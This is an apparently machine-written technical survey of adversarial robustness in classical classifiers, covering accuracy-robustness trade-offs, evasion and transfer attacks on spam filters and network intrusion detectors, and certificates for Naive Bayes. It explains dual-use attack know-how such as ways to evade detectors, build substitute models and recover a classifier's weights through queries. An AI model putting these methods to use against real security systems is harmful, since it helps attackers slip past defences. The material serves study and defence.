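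A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs misclassifies 1% of them. In 5% of inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong class while the weak features together usually point to the right one. The classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of these inputs, so when the strong and weak features conflict, it must follow the weak ones at least 80% of the time.

An attacker with a budget of 2η can create the same conflict in any input by moving the mean of every weak feature to the other class's value. The strong feature is still right in 95% of attacked inputs, but the classifier follows it at most a fifth of the time, so it gets at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% right. In the other 5%, all the evidence points to the wrong class. A classifier that got those inputs right would misclassify unaltered inputs that look the same. The general bound for a classifier with an ordinary error of at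 most δ is

robust accuracy ≤ δ·p/(1 − p)

A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can therefore reach at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy on both measures.

More training data can't remove this conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy, because it is a property of the task. The training method still determines which of the two a classifier favors. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the weak features are slightly stronger (η at least 4/√d), a linear SVM trained in the usual way has more than 99% ordinary accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, its ordinary and robust accuracy are both p.

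A similar pattern appeared with linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while robust training gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the label fell below a certain strength. Ordinary training on only the strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

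The proof applies to a task designed so that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks may be different, since people seem to recognise images both accurately and robustly. In their experiments, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training data was limited, most clearly on MNIST, and the conflict between accuracy and robustness appeared only as the training set grew.

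### Why robust learning needs more examples

The calculations so far use the true means. In practice, the learner has to estimate them, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that estimation errors matter much more under attack. In its model, the squares of the d means add up to d, so a typical mean has size about 1, and the noise may be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d. A single labeled example is then enough to reduce the ordinary error to 1%. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights.

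Averaging about ε²√d examples, up to a constant factor, is enough for a robust error of 1% with a fixed budget ε of up to 0.25. This number is provably close to the minimum. When the noise is at the top of its range and the means are random, any learning method that gets fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples has a robust error close to 50%, even if it can produce curved boundaries.

In a calculation with 10,000 features, means of 1 or −1 and a noise level of 6, weights taken from one example give an ordinary error of about 0.3%. With a perturbation budget of 0.25, the robust error is about 72%. Averaging three examples reduces the robust error to about 10%, and averaging five reduces it to 0.6%. By the formula, a million features require ten times as many examples as 10,000 features do.

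The reason is that most of each weight learned from one example is noise. In an unaltered input, these errors mostly cancel. An attacker moves each feature according to the sign of its learned weight, so the errors all add up.

Schmidt and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in deep networks. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial training produced a network that correctly classified all its training images, even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was 87% without an attack and only 47% with one.

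Dan and colleagues calculate how quickly the robust error approaches its minimum, without requiring independent features or low noise. For independent features with equal noise, their measure of difficulty is r = 2‖w‖₂/σ, where w is the vector of shrunken means. With n examples, the robust error exceeds its minimum by an amount of order

e^(−r²/8) · d/n

apart from smaller factors. They reach this rate by estimating the means and covariances and then shrinking the estimated means. They also prove that no method can do much better on the hardest tasks with a given r.

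Ordinary classification follows the same formula with the original means instead of the shrunken ones. In the example with a hundred weak features, r is 5.7 without an attacker and 3.5 against an attacker with a budget of 0.25. The exponential factor is about 12 times as large under attack, so a classifier needs roughly 12 times as many examples to get equally close to the minimum.

The averaging method of Schmidt and colleagues omits the shrinking. With unlimited data it produces the Naive Bayes weights, so its robust error in that example would be 19% instead of 4.0%.

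### Attacks that leave the true class unchanged

Robust error counts every input that the attacker can push across the boundary, even if the change makes the input look more like a real member of the other class. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) separate out the attacks that exploit a mistake in the classifier. They call an attack consistent if it flips the classifier's label without changing the true score, which determines each class's probability for that input.

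Suppose the true score is x₁, the learned score is 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, and the input is (0.5, −0.4). The learned score is 0.16 and its weights have length 1, so the L2 distance to the boundary is 0.16. A consistent attack can't change x₁, so it has to lower x₂ by 0.16/0.6 ≈ 0.27, which is more than 0.16. If the learned weights were proportional to the true ones, no consistent attack would exist.

This separates the two effects described above. In the example with a hundred weak features, Naive Bayes uses the true score, so all its additional errors under attack come from changes that actually make the other class more probable. A spam filter's operator would still count these as errors, because a disguised advertisement is spam however typical of legitimate mail its words are. In the calculation with 10,000 features and one training example, the weights are mostly wrong because there is too little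 data, which gives an attacker real mistakes to exploit. Even attacks that preserve the true score would produce an error of about 71%, compared with 72% for unrestricted attacks.

Vilucchio and colleagues study a slightly different task, in which all inputs come from one Gaussian distribution and a linear rule determines the labels. The inputs have length about 1 regardless of the number of features, d. For a typical imperfect classifier, a consistent attack of any fixed L2 length almost always exists once d is large enough. A length of about 1/√d, or 0.01 for 10,000 features, is enough to flip half the labels.

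More data reduced the error from both kinds of attack, and the error from consistent attacks fell faster. That error doesn't reach zero when the number of examples per feature stays fixed, because even the best estimate of the weights is imperfect. These figures are a lower limit, since an attack can change the true score a little without changing the true label.

### Unequal noise and attacks limited by length

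Whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends on how the size of the attack is measured. An attack limited to L2 length ε lowers y·score(x) by ε‖w‖₂, whatever the direction of the weights. Under this limit, if the features have equal, independent noise, the Naive Bayes weights minimise both ordinary and robust error. In the example with a hundred weak features, an attack of L2 length 1 raises the error of Naive Bayes to 3.4%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an error of 15.9% under the same attack.

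Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, covers L2 attacks when features are correlated or have different amounts of noise. If Σ is the covariance matrix and I the identity matrix, the best robust weights are

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where τ is the number for which τ‖w‖₂ equals the length of the attack. For independent features, this means wᵢ = μᵢ/(σᵢ² + τ). Adding τ to every variance limits the weight of features that have little noise, much like setting a minimum variance in Gaussian Naive Bayes.

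In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the pixel means lie 0.25 and 0.005 from the midpoint between the classes, and the standard deviations are 0.25 and 0.01. Naive Bayes gives the second pixel 12.5 times the weight of the first, and an attack of length 0.035 raises the classifier's error from 13.2% to 67%. The best weights against this attack correspond to τ = 0.01 and give the second pixel a seventh of the weight of the first. With these weights, the error is 15.8% without the attack and 19.4% with it.

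Kumano proves that when unequal noise makes the robust weights point in a different direction from the ordinary ones, the loss of ordinary accuracy persists even with unlimited data. The paper applies this to linear transformers, which are simplified versions of the networks behind language models and learn a new task from examples in their input without further training. After adversarial training on many related Gaussian tasks, such a network can approach the lowest robust error on a new task using only unaltered examples. To come equally close to the minimum error in each setting, it may need only one example for ordinary classification but on the order of √d examples under attack.

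In tests on photographs from Caltech-256, adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of ordinary transformers from 23.8% to 62.4% but lowered their ordinary accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. The theory also predicts a drop in ordinary accuracy, though these networks were not linear and the photographs were not Gaussian.

### Ignoring the rarest changes

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a less strict measure than robust error. An input counts as an error only if a change drawn at random from those within the budget causes a wrong label with probability greater than ρ.

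For two Gaussian classes with equal noise and an L2 budget, requiring a classifier to withstand all but the worst fraction ρ of random changes provably adds almost no error when there are many features. For any fixed ρ above zero, the gap between the lowest error under this requirement and the lowest ordinary error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of features, because a random change in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the weights. With 10,000 features and a budget of length 1, the largest effect left after ignoring the worst 1% of changes equals that of a worst-case attack of length 0.023. At ρ = 0, the gap doesn't disappear.

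This definition suits a sensor with random noise, but an attacker will look for the changes it ignores. On CIFAR-10, a network trained by this method classified 93.8% of unaltered images correctly. It classified 88.6% of images correctly under at least 99% of the random changes, but only 0.7% under a PGD attack. A network trained adversarially with PGD scored 84.4% on unaltered images and 47.1% under attack.

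### What real data change

The accuracy lost to robustness in these examples depends heavily on the assumption that the noise is independent. If the noise in every pair of the hundred weak features has a correlation of just 0.1, their errors no longer cancel well, and the ordinary error of Naive Bayes rises from 0.2% to 12%. Using only the strong feature still gives 2.3%, so dropping the weak features now improves both accuracy and robustness. A classifier that allowed for the correlations would reach 1.8%, only half a percentage point better than using the strong feature alone. Words and neighbouring pixels are usually correlated, so a calculation that assumes independence can greatly overstate how much accuracy a defender has to give up.

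The result also depends on the features being normally distributed. Schmidt and colleagues also study features that are always +1 or −1, each agreeing with its class slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, but linear classifiers can need a number that grows almost as fast as √d to resist small changes. Rounding each feature back to +1 or −1 before classifying removes the need for extra data, because it undoes any change smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. Rounding doesn't help a spam filter, since adding a word changes that word's feature completely.

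Real classes also rarely form a single symmetric cloud. Spam includes advertisements for many different products, and people write sevens with and without a crossbar, so a single mean describes neither class well. If the amount of noise differs between the classes, the best boundary is curved and the formula for the robust weights no longer applies.

Finally, the model lets the attacker change every feature by the same amount, but many attackers can't change some features. The SpamBayes attacker, for instance, couldn't choose the email headers. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) shows that preventing the attacker from changing some features eases the conflict between accuracy and robustness in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. It also does so in the example with a hundred weak features. If the attacker can't change 50 of them, the best robust classifier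 keeps those 50 at full weight. At a budget of 0.25, its robust error falls from 4.0% to 1.2%, and its ordinary error falls from 2.3% to 0.7%.

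## Simple and complex models attacked on the same security data

The Gaussian formulas show what a linear classifier gives up to be robust on artificial data. Comparing linear classifiers with deep networks and decision trees requires attacking them all on the same real data. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) ran 15 attacks against 12 classifiers. Their five datasets cover network intrusions, two collections of malware, traffic from Android malware, and spam links on Twitter.

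Their most complete results are for CICIDS2017, a network traffic dataset with 80 features per record. The attacker could change only the features a sender controls, and the program recalculated any features that depended on them. Before the attacks, every classifier detected at least 97% of the malicious traffic.

Six of the attacks follow the classifier's gradient, and six others only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Four of the latter estimate the gradient from the classifier's scores. The other two, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, are decision-based, meaning they use only the predicted label. Some attacks could change each feature by up to 0.05. Others could change any feature by more, as long as the changes added up to no more than 1. The table shows how often one attack of each kind succeeded.

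| Classifier | FGSM (gradient, 0.05 per feature) | JSMA (gradient, total of 1) | ZOSGD (scores, 0.05 per feature) | HopSkipJump (labels, total of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.20% | 98.44% | 5.94% | 39.79% |
| SVM | 97.93% | 98.44% | 2.06% | 99.74% |
| Multilayer perceptron (deep) | 99.48% | 98.71% | 84.75% | 76.56% |
| Transformer (deep) | 97.48% | 96.71% | 82.75% | 68.35% |
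| Decision tree | not applicable | not applicable | 33.85% | 99.74% |
| Random forest | not applicable | not applicable | 37.72% | 97.93% |

Every gradient attack succeeded more than 92% of the time against each of the four deep networks in the study. Gradient attacks don't work on decision trees, which apply a series of yes/no tests to single features and so have no gradient. The two decision-based attacks succeeded 88% to 99.7% of the time against a single tree and two methods that combine many trees. Zhang and colleagues conclude that logistic regression is the most robust model they tested.

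### Why logistic regression looked robust

Most malicious records must have scored too far above the threshold for FGSM to push them below it, because the 6.20% came from the strongest possible attack on a linear classifier with this kind of budget.

The other results support this. Three more gradient attacks with the same budget also succeeded exactly 6.20% of the time, as they should against a linear classifier. Three of the four score-based attacks succeeded 5.94% of the time, and the fourth 3.35%. A badly chosen setting in one attack would not produce such close agreement. Some of the 6.20% may be traffic that the classifier would have missed anyway, since it missed about 2% before any attack.

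The choice of budget made the difference. JSMA, which changes the features with the most influence on the output, succeeded 98.44% of the time against the same model, and so did DeepFool. Both had the budget that limits the total change to 1. For a linear classifier with weights w, the largest possible reductions in the score are:

0.05 per feature: 0.05 × ‖w‖₁

total change of 1: the largest absolute weight

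Changing one feature by 1 can lower a linear classifier's score more than changing every feature by 0.05 if the absolute value of that feature's weight is more than a twentieth of the sum of all the absolute weights. Suppose one of the 80 weights is 10 and the other 79 are 0.25 each, so that they sum to 29.75. A malicious record scores 3, and the threshold is zero. Changing every feature by 0.05 lowers the score by only 1.49, and the classifier still catches the record. Changing only the feature with weight 10 by 0.3 lowers the score by 3, which reaches the threshold. The total change is 4 in the first attack and 0.3 in the second.

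Feature scaling also matters, because it determines what a change of 0.05 means in bytes or seconds. Success rates alone can't separate its effect from that of the margins. The form of the model doesn't explain the low figure. The SVM in the same study was about as accurate, but FGSM succeeded against it 97.93% of the time. If that SVM was linear, the attack had very different success rates against two classifiers of the same form.

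Zhang and colleagues also found that, on this dataset, a detector trained on FGSM inputs stopped about 98% of the other attacks' inputs, except those from JSMA. When they averaged the training loss over several attacks, the detector still stopped only 4.91% of JSMA's inputs. It stopped 98.19% when they instead searched for the best weight to give each attack in training. They concede that neither budget describes a real attacker well, because some features of network traffic are much harder to change than others.

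### Query attacks that missed the weakness

Some attacks had low success rates because they failed to find adversarial examples that existed. HopSkipJump fooled logistic regression 39.79% of the time and Boundary Attack only 4.39%, although JSMA's results show that nearly every record could be changed within the same perturbation budget to fool the model. Against the SVM, three score-based attacks succeeded 2.06% of the time, about the share of malicious traffic it missed without an attack, whereas FGSM almost always succeeded with the same budget.

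An attacker who sees only labels could do much better against logistic regression by using Lowd and Meek's line searches to recover its weights. The searches take 11 or more tests per weight, so 80 features would take roughly 900 tests if the attacker can vary every feature freely.

### Kernel SVMs and hidden gradients

In experiments on images, linear classifiers are often the least robust. In *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning*, Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues (2018) trained a linear SVM, an RBF SVM and a neural network to tell threes from eights. Their attack picked pixels at random, changed each one slightly, and kept the change if it moved the score toward the other class. The attack needed a median of 903 attempts to fool the linear SVM, 1,699 for the RBF SVM and 1,911 for the network.

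The order changed when the models used only 17 of the 784 pixels, chosen because they varied a lot and were informative about the digit. All three models then made far fewer errors under attack, because with so few pixels an attacker has few small effects to add up. The linear SVM was slightly less accurate than the others without an attack but held up better as the attack grew.

The RBF SVM's advantage with all the pixels may also owe something to the attack. This classifier compares an input with stored training examples xᵢ:

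score(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₂²)

Here yᵢ is the example's class, αᵢ is a weight learned in training, and γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. At a distance of 5, the exponential is 0.29 if γ is 0.05, but only 0.000004 if γ is 0.5. With a large γ, the score is therefore almost flat in the space between the stored examples. A gradient attack that enters this space gets stuck, or keeps moving the sample away from its own class without bringing it any closer to the other.

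Han and Rubinstein (2017) measured the effect in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*. The attack had 30 steps to make the classifier label a handwritten one as a two. It always succeeded at γ = 0.05, but only 36.3% of the time at γ = 0.125 and 1.5% at γ = 0.5. Accuracy on normal digits stayed above 98%. On the Spambase emails, raising γ from 0.2 to 100 cut the success rate for disguising spam from 41.8% to 13.3%, again with hardly any change in accuracy. The attack always succeeded against linear SVMs trained on digits.

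To test whether the weakness was gone, Han and Rubinstein built a different attack for classifiers with many classes. Such a classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. An ordinary gradient attack lowers the top score, but the runner-up's score may fall with it, leaving the label unchanged. The new attack lowers the ratio of the top score to the second. Against an RBF SVM for all ten digits with γ = 0.5, it raised the success rate from 24% to 100%, and successful disguises needed about the same total change as before. The classifier had been just as easy to fool all along, but its flat score had given the ordinary attack too little gradient to follow.

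The new attack did less well on digits from US postal envelopes, where it raised the success rate from 38.2% to 71.2%. It tends to fail when the second-highest score is negative, and it can't work with only two classes. The low rates for ones and twos and for spam may therefore reflect some real robustness.

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024), in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, warn against relying on hidden gradients or on models without gradients. They attacked linear and kernel SVMs with many combinations of settings at once. Success depended mostly on the size of the permitted change and of each step, and longer-running attacks weren't necessarily better. A low success rate from a single combination of settings is therefore weak evidence that a nonlinear classifier is robust.

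### Making inputs on one model to fool another

An attacker can get around a hidden gradient by training a different model for the same task, making inputs that fool it, and sending them to the real target. Researchers call this transfer, and the attacker's own model a surrogate or substitute. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) give an approximate formula for the damage. If the attacker makes a change of L2 length ε in the direction that is best against the substitute, then

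increase in the target's loss ≈ ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. For two linear classifiers, θ is the angle between their weight vectors. Take the earlier classifier with weights (3, −4) and an input at an L2 distance of 0.7 from its boundary. If the attacker's substitute has weights (4, −3), cos θ is 24/25 = 0.96, so a change of 0.7/0.96 ≈ 0.73 is enough. The attacker loses almost nothing by having the wrong weights.

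In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested whether inputs made to fool one model also fool others, using five kinds of model trained on handwritten digits. Logistic regression was the easiest to fool with inputs made for another model of the same kind. Among five logistic regression models trained on separate sets of 10,000 digits, more than 94% of the inputs made for one also fooled any other. For deep networks, the lowest rate for any pair was 49%.

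Logistic regression was also a good substitute for some other models. A linear SVM misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial inputs made using logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The deep network was the hardest target, misclassifying at most 38.27% of the inputs made using any other kind of model.

Papernot and colleagues then attacked classifiers that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's online services, using only the labels the classifiers returned. They had 100 images of digits labeled this way and trained a substitute model on them. They then shifted each image slightly along the substitute's gradient, obtained labels for the new images, and retrained. Each round doubled the set, which reached 800 images after three rounds. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial images made with a logistic regression substitute, and Google's misclassified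 88.94%. When the substitute was a deep network trained on the same number of labels, Amazon's classifier misclassified 87.44%.

Amazon's service also used logistic regression, which helps explain why the simpler substitute did better against it. That advantage disappeared with 6,400 queries. The attack could change each pixel by 0.3, a change that is easy to see.

Demontis and colleagues compared simple and complex versions of each kind of model on handwritten eights and nines and on the Drebin malware features. They made a model simpler mainly by penalising large weights more heavily. The simpler version was the better substitute for evasion attacks. It changes less when the training data change, so its gradient is a more reliable guide to other models. Substitutes trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well.

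The simpler version of each model was also harder to fool as a target. However, nonlinear classifiers tended to be less vulnerable than linear ones, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' ranking. The attacks may explain part of the difference, because they can miss the best change to an input when the target is nonlinear, but not when it is linear.

Transferred attacks can also fool tree-based models. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that labeled an image an eight if one pixel was above 0.002 and a nine otherwise, so the attack only had to raise that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that slightly changes almost every feature is likely to cross such a threshold in most of the trees in a random forest. Forests were much more robust on Drebin, where the attacker could add only up to 30 features. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*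 (2026) also reports that small changes can defeat a random forest. An FGSM attack with a budget of 0.01 cut the forest's accuracy from 99.98% to 26.8%, while two neural networks lost accuracy more gradually. At a budget of 0.1, all three models were below 30%.

Whether an input transfers also depends on how far the attacker modifies it. Izmailov and colleagues stopped as soon as the linear SVM's label flipped, and their images had little effect on the RBF SVM or the network. Han and Rubinstein kept going after the substitute's label flipped, and their images fooled other RBF SVMs about two-thirds of the time.

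Poisoned training data can also transfer between models, but the best substitute for this attack is usually one whose penalty on large weights is similar to the target's. Random forests resisted the poisoned data well, as did neural networks when the data was created using simple linear substitutes. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these flexible models can fit a few odd examples without changing how they classify the rest.

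### Naive Bayes in the same tests

The CARE study left out Naive Bayes. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian, 2020) included it among 11 classifiers trained on NSL-KDD, an old collection of network traffic. The attacker could change 29 features with no limit on the total change, but could only increase most of them. Two of the attacks use evolutionary search, in which a program keeps varying the most promising candidates. A third trains a neural network to generate altered records, and a fourth tries random changes. The table shows the share of malicious records that each classifier labeled as normal.

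| Classifier | Unaltered | Particle swarm | Genetic algorithm | Neural network | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 40.9% | 83.0% | 88.3% | 48.1% | 80.4% |
| Logistic regression | 37.6% | 14.2% | 24.5% | 33.9% | 36.6% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 39.7% | 100.0% | 97.2% | 55.2% | 96.2% |
| SVM | 35.8% | 94.4% | 100.0% | 85.9% | 46.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 27.0% | 44.4% | 77.9% | 86.2% | 38.9% |
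| Random forest | 37.8% | 34.0% | 46.4% | 85.9% | 45.5% |

Naive Bayes did badly and logistic regression apparently did very well, but only Naive Bayes was attacked directly. The evolutionary attacks looked for changes that would fool a committee of four models: Naive Bayes, an SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The result for logistic regression therefore measures only how well those attacks transferred. The changes made malicious traffic easier for it to detect, and an attacker targeting it would have chosen different ones. The same changes almost always fooled linear discriminant analysis, which also has a linear boundary and wasn't on the committee.

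For Naive Bayes, the 88.3% is a lower limit, since an attack aimed at it alone would do at least as well under the same rules. But the model was already a poor detector, missing 41% of unaltered attacks. Alhajjar and colleagues did not try to tune any of the classifiers, so a carefully built Naive Bayes detector might give a different result.

*SIGMA* (2019) used a neural network to generate attack traffic that neither Naive Bayes nor a random forest could detect, even though the forest was 99.9% accurate on ordinary data. An SVM and a neural network did better, but for three of the attack types, more than 90% of the generated traffic still got past the detectors.

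On spam data, Naive Bayes lost slightly less accuracy under attack than a neural network and much less than a random forest. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) compares classifiers on the Spambase emails before and after an attack. The accuracy of Naive Bayes fell from 89.1% to 77.4%, and that of a two-layer neural network fell from 90.5% to 76.4%. The random forest fell from 94.6%, the highest of the three, to 66.3%, the lowest.

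## Calculating how much error a Naive Bayes prediction can withstand

When an attack fails, either the classifier is robust or the attack is weak, and the tests on kernel SVMs showed how hard it is to tell which. With Naive Bayes, it is often possible to calculate exactly how much error a prediction can withstand. The classifier multiplies a separate factor for each feature in each class, so the worst case for a prediction is usually the worst case for every factor at once. In a deep network, the effect of one change depends on the others, so finding the worst combination requires a search.

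The calculation can cover errors in the input, the learned probabilities or the training data. A spammer can change the input by adding a word. The learned probabilities can be wrong without any attacker, because the training set was small or mail has changed since. The training data may have gaps, or someone may have tampered with it. A prediction can withstand one kind of error but not another, so anyone giving a guarantee has to specify which kind it covers.

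### The fewest changes to an input

For Naive Bayes with two classes and yes/no features, the sort-and-take attack on the five-word filter already finds the fewest changes that flip a decision. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives the example of a university admissions classifier that assumes 30% of applicants belong in the admitted class and admits anyone whose probability of belonging there is at least 50%.

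| Feature | Share of admitted class | Share of rejected class | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good grades | 0.97 | 0.11 | 5.57 |
| Work experience | 0.96 | 0.10 | 5.38 |
| First application | 0.70 | 0.20 | 2.23 |
| Passed entrance exam | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.33 |

An applicant with all four features scores 5.82, which is a 99.7% probability of acceptance. Losing the good grades lowers the score to 0.26, which is still positive, so rejection takes two changes. An applicant missing only the exam has a probability of 98.9%, but losing the work experience as well cuts it to 29%, so one change is enough. Two applicants with nearly the same probability can therefore differ in how many changes it takes to reject them.

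Questions about the whole classifier are harder because they concern every possible input. A university might want to know how many changes an average decision withstands, or whether passing the exam could ever cause a rejection. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012, first published in 2003) answers such questions by converting, or "compiling", Naive Bayes into an ordered decision diagram, a chart that checks the features one at a time in a fixed order and ends in a yes or a no.

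The diagram stays small because different paths can share a node. Suppose the admissions diagram checks grades and work experience first. An applicant with both is always admitted, and an applicant with neither is always rejected. An applicant with only good grades has a running score of −1.78, and one with only work experience has −1.98. Either applicant needs both remaining features to be admitted, so the two paths can merge.

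After the diagram has checked k of n yes/no features, it has at most 2ᵏ paths. The remaining features can add at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different amounts to the score, so the running scores fall into at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 groups that lead to different decisions. The smaller limit applies at each level, so the diagram's size grows at most like 2 to the power n/2 instead of 2ⁿ.

Real diagrams were often far smaller than this limit. Chan and Darwiche built a diagram with 43,638 nodes for a classifier that sorts mushrooms by 22 attributes and has about 10¹⁴ possible inputs. A diagram of about 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds to build. They expect the method to handle about 50 attributes, far too few for a spam filter with thousands of words. Shih and colleagues prove that compiling even Naive Bayes is NP-hard, so some classifiers will probably always be too large to compile.

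Once the diagram exists, a program can find the fewest changes that would reverse the decision on an input by working backwards from the final answers. At each node, following the input's own value adds no changes and following another value adds one, and the program keeps whichever route to the opposite decision needs fewer changes. This takes time proportional to the size of the diagram. For classifiers in general, the problem is coNP-complete, according to *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020), so no fast method is likely to work in every case.

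The average over all 16 possible applicants is 1.25 changes. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* reports the same measure for two small neural networks that tell handwritten ones from twos and had been compiled into a related kind of circuit. One network was much more robust, with an average of 11.77 pixel flips compared with 3.62 for the other.

Compiling matters most for classifiers whose features interact, because the sort-and-take attack no longer finds the minimum for them. Shih and colleagues extended the method to latent-tree classifiers, in which hidden variables link the features, though the size limit rises to 2^(3n/4). *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) applies the idea to random forests and lists every way to flip a decision with the fewest changes. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) uses compiled diagrams to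 check how a classifier behaves.

The minimum number of changes is a certificate against a white-box attacker, since it covers every possible choice of features. However, it counts features rather than edits, and one edit may change many features, as the copied code did in the attacks on Drebin. A diagram can also account for features the attacker can't change. An applicant with good grades and work experience is admitted whatever the other two features are, so someone who can falsify only those two can't change the decision.

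### Errors in the learned probabilities

Chan and Darwiche also calculate how far one learned quantity can move before any decision changes. Their example classifier combines three pregnancy tests and gives a positive answer when the probability of pregnancy is at least 90%. Its prior probability of pregnancy is 87%, but any value from 68.4% up to 97% would leave the decision unchanged for each of the eight combinations of test results.

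In practice, all the probabilities are likely to be slightly wrong at once. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, measure how much of this error a single prediction can withstand. They surround the learned model with a neighbourhood of similar models and enlarge it until one of them predicts a different class. The neighbourhood's size when this first happens is the prediction's robustness value.

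The neighbourhood can allow several kinds of error. One is ε-contamination, in which any other distribution can replace a share ε of each probability distribution. A learned probability q can then range from (1 − ε)q to (1 − ε)q + ε. The method contaminates the distribution of the classes and, within each class, the distribution of every feature.

For each rival class, only the worst model in the neighbourhood needs checking, which avoids the impossible task of checking them all. Each word's probabilities in spam and in legitimate mail come from separate distributions, so one can fall while the other rises, and this can happen for every word at once. The worst model therefore gives every observed feature its lowest probability in the predicted class and its highest in the rival class. The class probabilities must add up to one, but moving the share ε to the rival class lowers the predicted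 class's probability and raises the rival's as far as possible.

If ĉ is the predicted class and c its only rival, the prediction changes when the two worst-case products are equal. Dividing both sides by the common powers of 1 − ε, and writing t for ε/(1 − ε), gives

P(ĉ) Πᵢ P(xᵢ | ĉ) = [P(c) + t] Πᵢ [P(xᵢ | c) + t]

The right side increases with t, so a binary search finds the solution quickly. With more than two classes, the competing class that reaches equality at the smallest t determines the value.

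Take a filter that uses only "free" and "offer", with the probabilities from the five-word filter and equally common classes. For a message containing both words, the equation is

0.5 × 0.40 × 0.30 = (0.5 + t)(0.05 + t)(0.06 + t)

The solution is t = 0.231, so the robustness value is ε = 0.188.

| Quantity | Spam, learned | Spam, worst case | Legitimate, learned | Legitimate, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
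| Share of all mail | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| "free" | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| "offer" | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.0015 | 0.032 |

The learned odds for this message are 40 to 1 for spam. If both words were a hundred times rarer in each class, with probabilities of 0.004 and 0.003 in spam and 0.0005 and 0.0006 in legitimate mail, the odds would still be 40 to 1, but the robustness value would be only 0.003. A tiny absolute error is enough to overturn evidence from rare words, and this cannot be detected from the predicted probability.

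The idea comes from the naive credal classifier, which Marco Zaffalon introduced in 2002. It replaces each probability in Naive Bayes with a set of possible values and returns every class that could still be the best choice. Ordinary classifiers tend to be less accurate on inputs for which the credal classifier returns more than one class. The amount of possible error in a credal classifier must be set in advance, whereas the robustness value is the amount at which a second class first appears.

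Detavernier and De Bock's *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (September 2026) extended the calculation to any neighbourhood that treats the distributions separately. It gives formulas for two more neighbourhoods, where δ is the size of the permitted error.

| Neighbourhood | Lowest value of a probability q | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination | (1 − δ)q | (1 − δ)q + δ |
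| Total variation | q − δ, but at least 0 | q + δ, but at most 1 |
| Chi-squared | q − √(δq(1 − q)), but at least 0 | q + √(δq(1 − q)), but at most 1 |

The chi-squared version allows less absolute error for rare features. Its limits have the same form as the sampling error of a proportion, so δ = 0.001 allows one standard error for a probability estimated from 1,000 examples. It is therefore well suited to cases where the main worry is a small training set.

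### Picking out unreliable predictions

If the robustness value is useful, predictions with low values should be wrong more often. Detavernier and De Bock test this by rejecting the least robust predictions first and measuring accuracy on the rest. They compare the results with uncertainty measures, the simplest of which is one minus the probability of the predicted class. Others use ten models trained on random resamples of the training data and measure the models' average uncertainty or how much they disagree.

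The 2025 experiments used artificial data with three classes and four features. The training sets had only 25 to 100 examples, and in some tests the training data came from a different distribution than the test data. The robustness values were about as good as the uncertainty measures when there were 100 training examples and the two distributions were the same. They did better when the training set was smaller or the distributions differed more.

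Results on real data were more mixed. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) tested the measures on 14 public datasets on subjects such as credit, heart disease and school grades, scoring each measure by its average accuracy over all rejection rates. For Naive Bayes, the robustness value with separately contaminated distributions was best on 6 datasets, while no uncertainty measure was best on more than 3. With only 50 training examples and a fifth of the feature values corrupted, the same robustness value was best on 9. But on one set of heart scans with normal training, the robustness value averaged 89%, compared with 95% for the best uncertainty measure.

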